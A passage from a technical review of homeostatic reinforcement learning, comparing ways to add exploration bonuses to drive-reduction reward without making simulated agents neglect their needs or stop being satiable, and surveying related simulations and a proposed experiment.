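r = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ otherwise

Above the threshold, no bonus competes with hunger, and the prospect of future bonuses gives the agent an extra reason to eat. Below it, the agent's reward is the ordinary weighted sum. In the earlier example of an agent that makes trips from home, a bonus of 0.2 led to trips of twenty steps and a peak drive of 2. A threshold of 1 shortens the trips to nine steps and lowers the peak drive to 0.9.

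The rule protects the agent's needs, at least roughly, but the agent never rests. After each meal the bonus is available again, and if it persists, the agent will always go back to exploring. The agent also has little reason to keep its drive at zero rather than somewhere below θ.

The threshold limits when the agent receives the bonus, but it doesn't cap the drive. If an agent is nine steps from food when its bonus stops, and its drive keeps growing by 0.1 per step, the drive will rise by another 0.9, to about 1.8, by the time it eats. The designer has to set the threshold low enough to allow for this growth on the way back to food.

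A more serious failure occurs when the agent doesn't know where food is, because the bonus disappears just when the agent needs to search. This is the problem of the unopened door again. If the agent has several needs, one that it cannot meet may keep the total drive above θ and stop all exploration, including the search for whatever would meet that need. Giving each need its own threshold could help, but the designer would then have to decide which threshold controls the bonus. A possible answer comes from older work on motivated agents. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) describes agents that learn separate values for each drive and act on the dominant one. Such an agent could explore when no drive is strong enough to take over.

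### A hard limit on deviation

Another option is to take the drive out of the reward and make it a constraint:

maximize Σₜ γᵗbₜ subject to Dₜ ≤ d at every step

The best policy then stays within the limit d however large the bonus is, provided that some policy can. But it need not seek the setpoint. For example, an agent with a limit of 2 has no direct reason to prefer a drive of 0 to one of 1.9. It may still eat a full meal to allow a longer trip, but a need that doesn't restrict exploration can stay near its limit indefinitely.

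The agent isn't satiable either, because all its reward comes from exploring. If the bonus fades to zero, the agent has nothing more to gain, even by returning to its setpoint. Under the weighted sum, the drive reward would still guide the agent after the bonus faded. A designer could restore some of this guidance by adding drive reduction to the objective inside the limit.

A strict limit can also put useful places out of reach. If the drive grows by 0.1 per step and the limit is 2, the agent can never go more than ten steps from its only known food, since it needs another ten to get back. It will never find a better source eleven steps away, however large the bonus is.

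The limit is also hard to keep during learning, because an agent that doesn't yet know which actions make it hungry may have to break the limit to find out. Amin and colleagues raise a similar concern about random exploration, which can repeatedly select unsafe actions, especially in robots. Designers can enforce the limit with a penalty whose weight rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while the agent stays within it. During training, this amounts to a weighted sum with a changing weight, and the limit becomes reliable only if the weight settles. If the agent starts outside the limit, or food runs out, no policy satisfies the constraint, and the formula doesn't specify what to do next.

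### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

It is possible to add reward without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard theorem. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Every policy that is optimal with F is also optimal without it, and the reverse.

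The proof uses Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

where E is the average over possible outcomes. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + F + γ maxₐ′ ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the same equation for a task whose reward is r + F and whose optimal values are Q* − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the ranking of actions in each state doesn't change. Klassen (2016) adds in a set of lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the same shift applies to every policy's values, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

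Klassen also recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm, without using a potential, rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for heading towards a goal but did not penalize it for heading away. The rider went in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With a potential, it would have lost as much reward by riding away as it gained by riding closer. Ng and colleagues show that the potential-based form is also necessary, in the sense that any other added reward can produce a suboptimal policy in some environment.

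The shaping term in drive-reduction reward, Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁, is potential-based, with Φ = −D, so only the deviation cost can oppose a bonus. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential-based shaping term F has the same effect on updates as adding Φ to the agent's initial values. For those algorithms, an agent trained on drive reduction learns exactly like one that receives only the deviation cost but starts with its value estimate for each state lowered by that state's D.

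A designer could also use a potential to encourage exploration by giving distant rooms a high Φ. The agent then starts with an optimistic estimate of those rooms and corrects it by visiting them. But this requires a fixed number for each state, which the usual exploration bonuses don't provide.

A count-based bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state, and a prediction-error bonus depends on everything the predictor has learned. The same move can earn a bonus of 1 today and 0.1 tomorrow, so neither bonus is a function of the state or transition alone. They also don't subtract reward when the agent leaves a novel state, as potential-based shaping would. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore warns that such rewards may change the optimal policy, though it notes that they work well in many experiments.

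### Making the agent repay the bonus

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the theorem to bonuses that depend on history. They start from the fact that any reward is the difference between two returns. If Uₜ is the discounted sum of bonuses from step t to the end of the episode, then

bₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁

This already has the shaping form, with Φₜ = −Uₜ. It doesn't make the bonus harmless, because that potential depends on what the agent does. The extended theorem requires the potentials left over at the start and end of the sum to have a combined value that the current action cannot affect. Forbes and colleagues achieve this by paying the bonus normally until the last step and then taking it all back. In an episode of N steps, the final bonus becomes

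b′ = −( b₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + b₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + b_(N−2)/γ )

Dividing by powers of γ offsets the delay, so the discounted total is zero whatever the agent does. This method is called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The proof requires that episodes end and that the bonus doesn't depend on later actions. Bonuses based on counts, prediction error or random network distillation meet the second condition, but empowerment, a reward for being able to influence future states, usually doesn't.

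A homeostatic agent may live for a very long time, which makes a single deduction at the end impractical. In their longer paper, Forbes and colleagues generalize the method so that the deduction can come after a fixed delay. With a delay of ten steps and γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 leads to a deduction of about 1.11. The algebra also works for an endless life if the bonuses are bounded, since each bonus still cancels against its own deduction. If the agent can die, the designer has to apply all outstanding deductions at death, or the agent could keep bonuses by dying.

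In principle this rule is ideal, because a bonus of any size leaves the best policy as setpoint-seeking and as satiable as it was without the bonus. The guarantee also preserves existing faults, such as an undiscounted agent's lack of any reason to stay near its setpoint.

The guarantee covers the optimal policy, but not the policy an agent actually learns or its behavior during learning. Deducting the bonus later cancels any long-run gain from it, so an agent that predicted its total reward perfectly would ignore the bonus. The method works because the agent hasn't learned this yet, and Forbes and colleagues present the late deduction as an advantage because it makes this hard to learn. Until the agent learns it, it may explore while starving, just as it would under a fixed sum. If it learns too soon, it may stop exploring before it has found food.

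Large deductions can interfere with learning as well. In an episode of 640 steps with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step becomes a deduction of about 615 on the last. The deviation cost for one step at a drive of 1 is only 0.01, so a learner could easily miss it when its value estimates must also account for deductions of that size. Forbes and colleagues describe a related bias, in which the agent learns that places it tends to reach late in an episode are bad. They reduce it by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus the agent receives. Without that adjustment, their agent failed to learn a small key-and-door task in two of three settings, even though the theorem applied to it.

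Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, report that neither PIES nor the repayment methods beat a plain bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. Their alternative, ADOPS, estimates the value of each action with and without the bonus. If the bonus would change which action is best, ADOPS adjusts it just enough to keep optimal actions optimal and inferior ones inferior. It needs no final step, and the bonus can continue indefinitely. With exact values, a sated homeostatic agent would gain nothing from leaving its setpoint. With learned values, this protection is only as accurate as the estimates, and here too it may depend on differences of about 0.01.

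*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when these guarantees survive replay buffers, which store old experience for reuse, and reward normalization, which rescales rewards during training. Either could prevent a bonus and its later deduction from cancelling exactly. For example, if the program halves the reward scale between the two, the agent keeps about half the bonus. Bahrpeyma also considers it an open question how the speed at which a shaping reward changes relates to how stably the agent learns.

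### A separate policy for exploring

The designer can avoid combining the rewards at all. An exploring policy trains on the bonus alone and gathers experience. A second policy, the target, learns from that experience but receives only the homeostatic reward. One suitable method is Q-learning, which updates the target's values after each recorded step by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

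where η is the learning rate. The update assumes that the agent will take the best next action according to Q, whatever the explorer actually did next, so the target can learn about eating from a policy that hardly ever eats on purpose.

The bonus never enters the target's reward, so the target has the same best policy as an agent without a bonus, whatever the bonus or discount factor. The target can be both setpoint-seeking and satiable. PIES achieves part of this separation by keeping task values apart from advice, but a single agent acts on a mixture of the two until the weight on the advice reaches zero.

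The explorer has neither property. This doesn't matter much in a simulator that can restart after every death. In a single robot or animal, both policies share one body, and the explorer can use up its energy before the target policy has learned anything. The designer then needs a rule for when the target policy takes over. A drive threshold is an obvious candidate, but it brings back the problems of thresholds.

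The target also depends on which states the explorer visits. An explorer that is usually hungry will provide little experience of being full, so the target may never learn to stop eating. Computing novelty over internal as well as external states would fill some of these gaps, but it would also make the explorer seek out dangerous energy levels. If the designer knows how food changes energy, the program can fill gaps without those visits by taking a recorded meal, substituting a different starting energy and recomputing the drive reward. A meal eaten at an energy of 2 can then also teach the target what would have happened at 9.

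After deployment the target no longer explores. If its food source disappears, it has to rely on old data or call the explorer back.

### The rules compared

The entries below assume a persistent bonus and an agent that reaches the best policy for its reward.

| Rule | Setpoint-seeking | Satiable | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Approximately, if the bonus is small | No | A weight that is safe in one world is too large in another |
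| Weight reduced to zero | Once the weight is low enough | Once the weight is zero, or earlier if exploring makes the agent hungry | The schedule ends too early or too late, and the bonus doesn't return if the world changes |
| Cap at a third of the level reward | Yes, with at most 1.5 times the deviation | Yes | The agent explores only when it is needy |
| Cap at a third of drive-reduction reward | No | No | The agent can farm the bonus by raising and lowering its drive |
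| Bonus only below a drive threshold | Roughly to the threshold | No | A hungry agent gets no bonus for finding food |
| Hard limit on deviation | Stays within the limit but need not return to the setpoint | No | Learning may break the limit, and distant food stays out of reach |
| Policy-invariant bonus | As without the bonus | As without the bonus | The learner may not reach the best policy, and may neglect its needs on the way |
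| Separate exploring policy | Target yes, explorer no | Target yes, explorer no | The explorer may starve, and gaps in its data mislead the target |

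## Simulations of homeostatic agents with added reward, and of agents that explore without it

The closest published simulation to a homeostatic agent with a bonus is a model of junk food. Keramati and Gutkin wanted to explain binge eating, in which people eat compulsively even when they aren't hungry. They cite findings that stimulating the brain's reward circuitry, or giving drugs that activate dopamine receptors, can cause overeating long after the body has enough energy. This suggested to them that the appeal of very palatable food doesn't depend on need, hence the constant T that their model adds to the drive-reduction reward:

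r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Here H is the agent's internal state and K is the amount a meal adds to it. Normal food has a T of zero.

### Eating past the setpoint

Each simulated agent starts 50 units below its setpoint. Both foods have the same nutritional content, so they differ only in T. In the first task, one group of agents can choose normal food or nothing, and another can choose palatable food or nothing. The internal state rises to the setpoint and stays there with normal food, but settles above it with palatable food, and the agents given palatable food eat more in total. In the second task, the agent can choose normal food, palatable food or nothing. It prefers the palatable food and again keeps its internal state above the setpoint.

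A small example shows where the eating stops. Suppose the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint and a meal adds 1 unit. For an agent already x units above the setpoint, the next meal earns

x² − (x + 1)² + T = T − 1 − 2x

so eating pays while x is less than (T − 1)/2. If T is 9, the first four meals past the setpoint earn 8, 6, 4 and 2. A fifth would earn nothing, so the agent stops 4 units too high. An agent that starts from a fractional level can end slightly higher, since a meal at 3.9 still pays and takes it to 4.9. This agrees with Keramati and Gutkin's result that T acts like a shift of the setpoint by T/(2K), which is 4.5 here. They also offer a second reading of the same algebra, in which the agent behaves as if it underestimated its energy by 4.5 units. On either reading, more filling food does less harm. If a meal added 3 units, the same T would shift the setpoint by only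 1.5.

This agent is still satiable. At 4 units above the setpoint, it gains nothing from another meal, and if its body burns energy at a fixed rate, it can rest until it has burned some off. It receives T for each meal that replaces burned energy, but it needs the same number of these meals at any energy level, so those rewards don't affect where it settles.

That changes if the agent can choose to burn energy, say by running in circles. Each unit burned makes room for another meal with a T of 9. When γ is close to 1, the changes in drive nearly cancel over each cycle of eating and running, but the bonus doesn't, so the best policy is to eat and run forever. Keramati and Gutkin's agent avoids this farming only because it can't choose to burn energy.

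The drive keeps the overshoot finite. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, describe an earlier study by Yoshida and co-workers in which a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. This is roughly what the formula predicts if we keep T and remove the drive.

### Overshoot is not neglect

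The over-eating agent has too much of what it needs, whereas the usual worry about exploration bonuses is that the agent will neglect its needs because something else gives more reward.

With the same numbers, an agent can end up below its setpoint instead of above it. Suppose energy falls by 1 unit per step, and at each step the agent either eats 1 unit, which keeps its energy level, or explores, which earns a bonus of 9. If it is x units below the setpoint, exploring raises its drive from x² to (x + 1)², so the net reward is 9 − 1 − 2x, as before. The agent therefore explores until it is 4 units short, and then has to eat at every step to stay there. Its drive is 16, the same as for the agent that was 4 units over. An experimenter who recorded only the drive could not tell an agent with an energy reserve from one that is short of energy.

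In this example the agent misses a meal whenever it explores, which limits the neglect. Other layouts have no such limit. If a meal restores 2 units, the agent can eat on every other step and explore on the rest without getting any hungrier, so it never stops exploring. And if food and novelty are in different places, as in the two-place world, a persistent bonus only has to exceed the deviation cost, (1 − γ)D, to keep the agent away from food permanently. The reward from palatable food is self-limiting because the agent gets it only by eating, which pushes the internal state further from the setpoint. Most novelty doesn't fill the agent up, so the over-eating model probably understates what a novelty bonus could do.

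T also never fades, so it models a persistent bonus. Suppose instead that the Nth meal had a T of 9/√N. An agent starting at −50 would eat 50 meals to reach its setpoint. The next meal would have a T of about 1.26, which exceeds the penalty of 1 for overshooting, but the penalty for the meal after that would exceed its T. The agent would end 1 unit above its setpoint instead of 4. By the 81st meal, T would have fallen to 1, and eating at the setpoint would give no net reward.

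### Exploring by accident

If homeostatic agents explored well enough without a bonus, there would be little reason to risk adding one. The simplest case is the random walk that Keramati and Gutkin used to show how an agent with no prior knowledge avoids dangerous extremes. On each trial, the agent moves its one internal variable up or down by 1. The variable starts at 30, and its setpoint is 0. The agent initially values every action at zero, so at first it is equally likely to move the variable in either direction.

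A single agent run for a million trials never went beyond 40. Among 100,000 agents run for 1,500 trials each, the average internal state converged on the setpoint, and the largest deviation was 61. Without learning, the largest deviation would have been roughly 200.

Keramati and Gutkin found that agents stayed near the setpoint regardless of the starting point, the amount of random choice, the shape of the drive or the discount factor. This held even at γ = 1, where maximizing total reward does not require staying near the setpoint. Presumably the early punishments push a learner back toward the setpoint long before it could learn that later rewards cancel them out. The algebra can therefore underestimate how well a learner stays near the setpoint.

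Still, a deviation of 61 means that at least one agent more than doubled its initial distance from the setpoint. Whether that is safe depends on how large a deviation would be fatal, and agents in this simulation cannot die. The environment is also unusually easy, because every action changes the internal state immediately and the agent can always undo its last step.

The continuous-time agents of Laurencon and colleagues move around a closed two-dimensional space, where they have to discover the fixed location of each resource. They can walk, run, eat or sleep. Walking too much tires them until they have to stop, and their internal resources drain even when they do nothing. With probability ε, an agent takes a random action. Otherwise it picks the action that looks best according to two neural networks, one predicting how its body and surroundings will change and the other estimating its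 future deviation from the setpoint.

The 2024 version, by Laurencon and colleagues, has two resources, with setpoints of 1 and 2, and the agent starts with very little of either. Both levels fall below zero while the agent wanders in search of food. By 6,000 iterations it is beginning to regulate the first resource, by 8,000 it is approaching the setpoint for the second, and by 14,000 it stays near both setpoints and walks directly to whichever resource it needs.

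Random exploration worked, but the agent went through what the researchers call a "shock state" on the way. It survived because the simulation let it continue with negative resources. The protection that Keramati and Gutkin found doesn't apply here, because energy drains in every direction until the agent finds food, so turning back does not undo the last step.

About 30% of this agent's actions over its lifetime were exploratory. Its reward doesn't favour exploring at the setpoint, but it still leaves because the program chooses some of its actions at random. A satiable agent can therefore look restless, and an experimenter who measured satiability by how much the agent moved would wrongly classify it as insatiable.

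Larger deep-learning agents have mostly faced the problem in worlds where food is easy to find. In the nutrition study by Yoshida and colleagues, a four-legged animal with eight joints to control lives in a walled arena with ten balls of each of two foods, and can detect food up to 5 metres away. In the simplest of the three metabolisms they simulated, a ball restores 0.1 units of one nutrient, which the animal uses up in about 33 seconds. Starting at the setpoint, it would starve after about five and a half minutes without food. To survive a full 50-minute episode, it has to eat around 80 balls of each food.

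The animal learned to do this without a novelty bonus. It trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that samples actions from a probability distribution, so early in training it moves mostly at random and sometimes finds food. Yoshida and colleagues report that the trained animals reproduced long-term feeding patterns seen in real ones, including how they compromise when no available food has the right balance of nutrients. Their reward also includes small penalties for effort and posture, which favor staying still, whereas an exploration bonus favors moving. The study therefore shows that agents can maintain homeostasis when the reward includes a small unrelated term, but it doesn't show that they can when that term rewards exploration.

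In their perspective article, Yoshida and colleagues describe movement as a side effect of regulation, because a hungry agent has to move to eat. That seems right for an arena full of food, but it is less helpful to an agent whose food is behind a door it has never opened.

### One network for each need

Giving an agent several competing needs can also make it explore without a bonus. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a small grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. The agent starts in the centre. It sees the resource levels in the 3-by-3 block of cells around it and its own four internal levels, which start at 0.5 and have setpoints of 5. Each internal level drops by 0.004 per step, and standing on a resource raises the matching one. The resources never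 run out, but an agent that stays in one corner slowly runs short of the other three. The agent has to learn during a single run of 30,000 steps, without resets.

The simulations compared two designs. The first was a single network that learned from one reward, the reduction in a drive computed from all four levels. The second had four smaller networks, one for each need, which together had about as many adjustable parameters as the single network. Each of the four received the same input as the single network but learned only from the reduction in its own drive. The program added up the four networks' value estimates for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total.

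Both designs also took some random actions. Dulberg and colleagues started the random share at 100% and reduced it steadily to 1%, varying the length of this phase from one step to 10,000. They measured the average deviation from the setpoints over the second half of the agent's life. The single network did better the longer the phase lasted, but the length made little difference to the modular agent. Even when the phase lasted only one step, with 1% random actions from then on, the modular agent did as well as the best single networks or better.

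Their explanation is that "exploitation from the perspective of one module is exploration from the perspective of another." Suppose the agent is hungry and thirsty and has found food but not water. The food network's estimates dominate, so the agent goes to the food corner. On the way it passes through cells that are new to the water network. The water network learns from the trip, because a network trained by Q-learning can learn from moves it did not choose. As the agent fills up, staying brings the food network less reward, and the other three networks have more influence on the next move. The agent therefore keeps visiting new places without any reward for novelty.

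This is attractive for satiability because all the reward is still drive reduction, so exploration gives the agent no reason to be anywhere but at its setpoints. The competition between needs also weakens as they are met, whereas a persistent bonus would keep rewarding the agent. But this kind of exploration depends on the agent having several needs that pull it in different directions. An agent with one need has no competing need to divert it, and an agent that could meet all four needs in the same corner would have no reason to visit the other three corners.

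Dulberg and colleagues propose the mechanism as a hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't isolate it. It measured deviation rather than how much of the grid each agent visited. Learning about only one need is also easier for a network, which could reduce the benefit of a long random phase even if the agent explored no more than before. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a longer paper by the same four researchers, extends the comparison to more environments. It again reports that exploration emerged from the modular design, and that modular agents coped better as the number of needs grew and when the environment changed.

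A second test in the 2022 paper is relevant to bonuses, though the researchers did not design it for that. Halfway through the agent's life, they fixed one internal level at 20, far above its setpoint of 5, so that the agent could not change it. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single-network agent lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

The researchers treat this as a test of robustness to unfamiliar inputs. But all the modular agent's networks received the same unfamiliar input, so something else probably contributed. The single network's drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers of the deviations, so one large deviation nearly eliminates the reward for correcting smaller ones. When one need is 1 unit short and the rest are met, the drive is 1, and fixing the shortage earns a reward of 1. When another level is also stuck 15 units too high,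 the drive is about 225, and fixing the same shortage earns about 0.002.

This would matter a lot if the agent also had a bonus. Dulberg and colleagues used γ = 0.5, which worked best for the single network. At that setting, the penalty for staying 1 unit short of one resource is 0.5 per step, so a bonus of 0.01 is negligible. With the stuck need, the penalty falls to about 0.001 per step, and the same bonus is about nine times as large. A bonus tuned on an agent with working sensors could outweigh the agent's needs as soon as one sensor failed. In the modular agent, each need keeps its own reward at full strength.

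### The experiment that is missing

None of these simulations adds a novelty bonus to a drive. A brief search found no study that gives a count-based or curiosity bonus to an agent with a physiological drive and measures how far its internal state strays from the setpoint. The search may have missed relevant work, particularly in robotics. Pre-registered deep-learning tests of a satiable need to explore are similar but address a different question.

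*Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation* (Magrans de Abril, 2018) adds a homeostatic term to a curiosity reward. The term regulates the agent's familiarity with its situation, as *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (2018) explains for the same kind of reward, and does not involve hunger or any other bodily need.

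The missing experiment would not be expensive. The grid of Dulberg and colleagues is a good starting point, because it already has a working agent and a measure of deviation. It would need a few changes:

- An action for staying put. Their agents can only move in four directions, so a satiable one has no way to show that it would rather rest.
- A limit at which the agent dies, so that a starving explorer doesn't get a second chance.
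- A richer food source that is hard to reach by random moves. Otherwise the bonus has no useful job to do, and the experiment can only find harm.
- An area with no food where new things keep appearing. If the grid has 121 cells and the agent visits them evenly for 30,000 steps, a bonus of 1/√N falls to about 6% of its first value. That tests a fading bonus but not a persistent one.

The agents would then receive no bonus, a bonus that fades, or a bonus that persists, with each bonus tested at several sizes. The discount factor has to vary too, because the algebra's clearest prediction is about its effect. If one need is short and the others are met, the drive on this grid is the shortage squared. A persistent bonus of 0.05 should then make it worthwhile for an agent to tolerate a shortage of about 0.3 units at γ = 0.5, 0.7 units at γ = 0.9 and 2.2 units at γ = 0.99. If the measured shortages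 didn't grow this way, either the learners weren't close to their best policies or the analysis leaves out something important. Agents without a bonus might also regulate badly at γ = 0.99, so each agent with a bonus needs to be compared with one without a bonus at the same discount factor.

Two more control groups would help to explain any harm. Agents in the first would receive no bonus but would take enough random actions to cover as much of the grid as the bonus group does. If they went equally hungry, the cause would be the travelling and not the reward. Agents in the second would receive the same bonuses as another agent had, at the same times, whatever they did. These bonuses can't make one action better than another, so if this group strayed from its setpoints, the extra reward must be disturbing the learning itself.

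The experimenter should record signed deviations separately for each need, to distinguish overshoot from neglect. The most informative period is late in life, when the agent has learned where everything is and has just eaten, because a satiable agent should then stay put.

An even simpler version needs no grid. In the random walk of Keramati and Gutkin, one could add a bonus for internal states that the agent has rarely visited. With a linear drive, a step outwards brings a punishment of 1 and a step back brings a reward of 1, so for an agent that looks only one step ahead, a first-visit bonus above 2 makes stepping to a new extreme more rewarding than stepping back. The next extreme is always new, so the agent might never turn back. With a steeper drive, it should stop where the punishment for one more step exceeds the bonus. The largest deviation among 100,000 such agents could then be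 compared with 61.

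## Simulations in which exploration has its own setpoint or stopping rule

An exploration bonus would threaten satiability less if an agent could get enough exploration, as it can get enough food. Several research groups have built agents that come close to this. Some balance curiosity against a preference for the familiar, some get less reward from what they have already learned, and one stops searching once it has found its target. Most of these agents have no body to regulate, so their results are evidence about whether exploration stops, but not about how it affects hunger.

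Two of the papers call part of their method "homeostatic", but neither agent has a bodily variable to keep at a setpoint. Magrans de Abril and Kanai use the word for familiarity. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, use it for a preference for predictable states, which they call a comfort zone.

### Curiosity with a pull towards the familiar

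The agent of Magrans de Abril and Kanai has two models that predict its next state. Model f uses the current state s and the action a. Model k also uses a′, the action that the agent will take after this one. If s′ is the state that actually follows, the reward is

r = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖ − α ‖s′ − k(s, a, a′)‖

The first term is an ordinary prediction-error bonus. The second is a penalty that is small where k predicts well, which the researchers take as a sign that the agent is familiar with the situation. The reward is therefore highest where f predicts badly and k predicts well, and α sets how much familiarity counts.

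With α above 1, this formula can penalize surprise instead of rewarding it. If both models err by 0.5 and α is 7, the reward is 0.5 − 3.5 = −3, whereas a place that both models predict perfectly gives 0. If the two models erred equally everywhere, the agent would do best to go where nothing surprised it and stay there. That would be a kind of stopping rule, but the experiments didn't test it. They tested how well the agent learned to predict its world.

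That world was a 40-by-40-unit square divided into three rooms. Each episode lasted 10 steps, and the agent chose half of its actions at random. After 150,000 episodes, the researchers measured the error of f on ten million random test moves. Among the values of α they tried, the highest, 7, gave the lowest mean squared error, 0.87, but an agent that moved entirely at random had an error of only 0.67. They explain that every episode began in a random place, so a random agent reached all parts of the world anyway. In *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, they reduced the error to 0.55 by raising the share of random actions to 90%.

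Curiosity had a clearer advantage when every episode began in the bottom room and the researchers counted visits to the top room, two doors away. The random agent reached the top room only 145 times on average in 150,000 episodes. The curious agent reached it far more often at every α, and a well-chosen α increased its visits further.

The familiarity term seems to have made exploration more selective rather than shorter. At α = 7, the agent learned to position itself near the doors, where movement is hardest to predict. In a deterministic world like this one, both models could eventually learn to predict movement there too, and the reward would fade everywhere. But the program also divides the reward by the spread of all past rewards, which could slow the fading, as it could with random network distillation.

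### Boredom as a stopping rule

Yu and colleagues use a different pair of models. A forward model, P, predicts the next state from the current state and action. A second model, Q, doesn't know the action, so it has to average over whatever the agent usually does. The researchers associate boredom with Q learning to close the gap between its predictions and those of P. The reward is the amount by which each update closes it:

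r = KL( P ‖ Q before the update ) − KL( P ‖ Q after it )

This has the same form as drive reduction. While the agent keeps to one routine, Q gets better at predicting the results, the gap stops shrinking and the reward runs out. Yu and colleagues compare this to how food loses its value for an animal that is full. They reward progress instead of the gap itself because, they argue, an agent rewarded for the gap would tend in practice to narrow its behaviour to a single action.

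An agent that is bored with one routine can still earn reward from another. Q averages over the agent's habits, so a change of habits makes Q wrong again, and correcting it earns reward again. If the agent alternated between two routines, and Q partly forgot each one while learning the other, every switch would earn reward even though nothing in the world was new, which would be a case of farming. The limit on total learning progress doesn't apply here, because the formula rewards relearning without penalizing forgetting. The algorithm also trains on stored experience, which should reduce the forgetting but might not eliminate it.

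Yu and colleagues considered a satiable version, in which an agent with nothing left to learn from its actions might stop acting and save energy. They instead developed a version in which a bored agent looks for new things to do.

They tested it on an agent moving around a square in which one point pulled it in and others pushed it away. The agent could choose among 121 accelerations. It collected experience for 30,000 steps, then trained for another 30,000 without acting. The researchers ran each variant 128 times. The final prediction error, as a percentage of the largest distance in the test data, was 1.24% for the agent with boredom and 1.29% for one that earned reward for ordinary learning progress. A random walker, which the attracting point captured, had an error of 22.1%. A model trained on evenly sampled data, which no agent could have collected, had an error of 0.84%.

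Curiosity therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement over random movement, and boredom added very little. The difference between 1.24% and 1.29% was statistically reliable, but both agents covered about the same share of the square. An experiment on satiability would have had to run until the reward faded and then check whether the agent came to rest.

### Curiosity that ends with an answer

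In *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) criticize the usual bonuses for encouraging an agent to return to whatever earned the bonus. They give the example of a person who wonders what is written on the far side of a mug and, after turning it round and reading it, has no reason to read it again. They built an agent in which one place triggers curiosity and a different place satisfies it.

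The agent moves sideways, upwards or diagonally upwards on an 11-by-11 grid. Moving up from the top row takes it to the middle of the bottom row. Each time the agent visits the central square, the program picks a random target in the second row from the top and gives the agent a temporary value function, V_c. This function is zero at the target and negative elsewhere, so following it leads the agent straight to the target. When the agent arrives, the program sets V_c to zero everywhere and the search ends.

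A separate, persistent value function, V, stores the agent's long-term preferences. After a move from square x to square x′, the program adjusts V(x) in proportion to

δ = R + γV(x′) − [ V(x) + V_c(x) ]

R is the reward from the environment, which is always zero here. Since V_c is never positive, subtracting it can only raise V. Algebraically, this is the ordinary update with an extra reward of −V_c(x), so the agent in effect learns from a bonus on each step of a search. It can't prolong the search to collect more of the bonus, because it follows V_c, not V, while it is curious.

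Ady and colleagues ran 30 trials of 5,000 steps. The central square gained the most value, and the agent learned a direct path to it. The targets gained little value, so the agent did not learn to return to them for their own sake.

The agent can satisfy its curiosity in each search, but this doesn't stop it from starting another. The shortest round trip from the centre to a target and back takes 11 steps, so in 5,000 steps the agent could satisfy its curiosity about 450 times and still have a reason to return to the centre. Ady and colleagues intended this behaviour, which they call voluntary exposure and compare to people picking up puzzles and mystery novels. In a homeostatic agent, it would act as a persistent bonus attached to one place, and the agent might go hungry to collect it.

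The researchers programmed the central square never to run out of questions. If it did, V_c would stay at zero, and with γ below 1 the same update would gradually lower the values the agent had learned. The agent would then lose its preference for the centre, so this design would be satiable in any world with a limited number of questions.

The longer paper by the same four researchers, *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), distinguishes answering a question from feeling that one completely understands a topic. A learner whose question has been answered may immediately become curious about something else. The paper also describes transience, in which curiosity ends when something diverts the learner's attention. The prototype doesn't have this property, but it would suit a homeostatic agent well. If hunger above some level erased V_c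 and the agent stopped returning to the centre while hungry, it could drop a search halfway and go to eat.

### Agents that avoid surprise

Keramati and Gutkin show that a drive can be read as surprise. Suppose an agent expects its energy h to follow a bell curve around a setpoint s, with standard deviation σ. The surprise at finding the energy at h is the negative logarithm of its probability density:

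−log p(h) = (h − s)² / (2σ²) + constant

This is the squared distance from the setpoint, apart from the scale and the constant. An agent that minimizes surprise and receives a curiosity bonus is therefore closely related to a homeostatic agent with a bonus.

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built such agents. SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. Its reward is

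r = log p(s′)

where s′ is the new state and p is a probability model fitted to the states that the agent has visited so far in the current episode. For simulated robots, p is a bell curve for each measurement, and the reward becomes

r = −Σᵢ [ log σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) ]

where sᵢ is now the i-th measurement of the new state, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that measurement so far.

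This resembles the level reward, −D, more than drive reduction, so a bonus has to be large to outweigh it. The other difference from a homeostatic agent is that μ is learned. After a thousand steps at an energy of 2, μ is close to 2, and a meal that took the agent to 10 would be very surprising. The agent seeks a setpoint only in the sense that it returns to familiar states.

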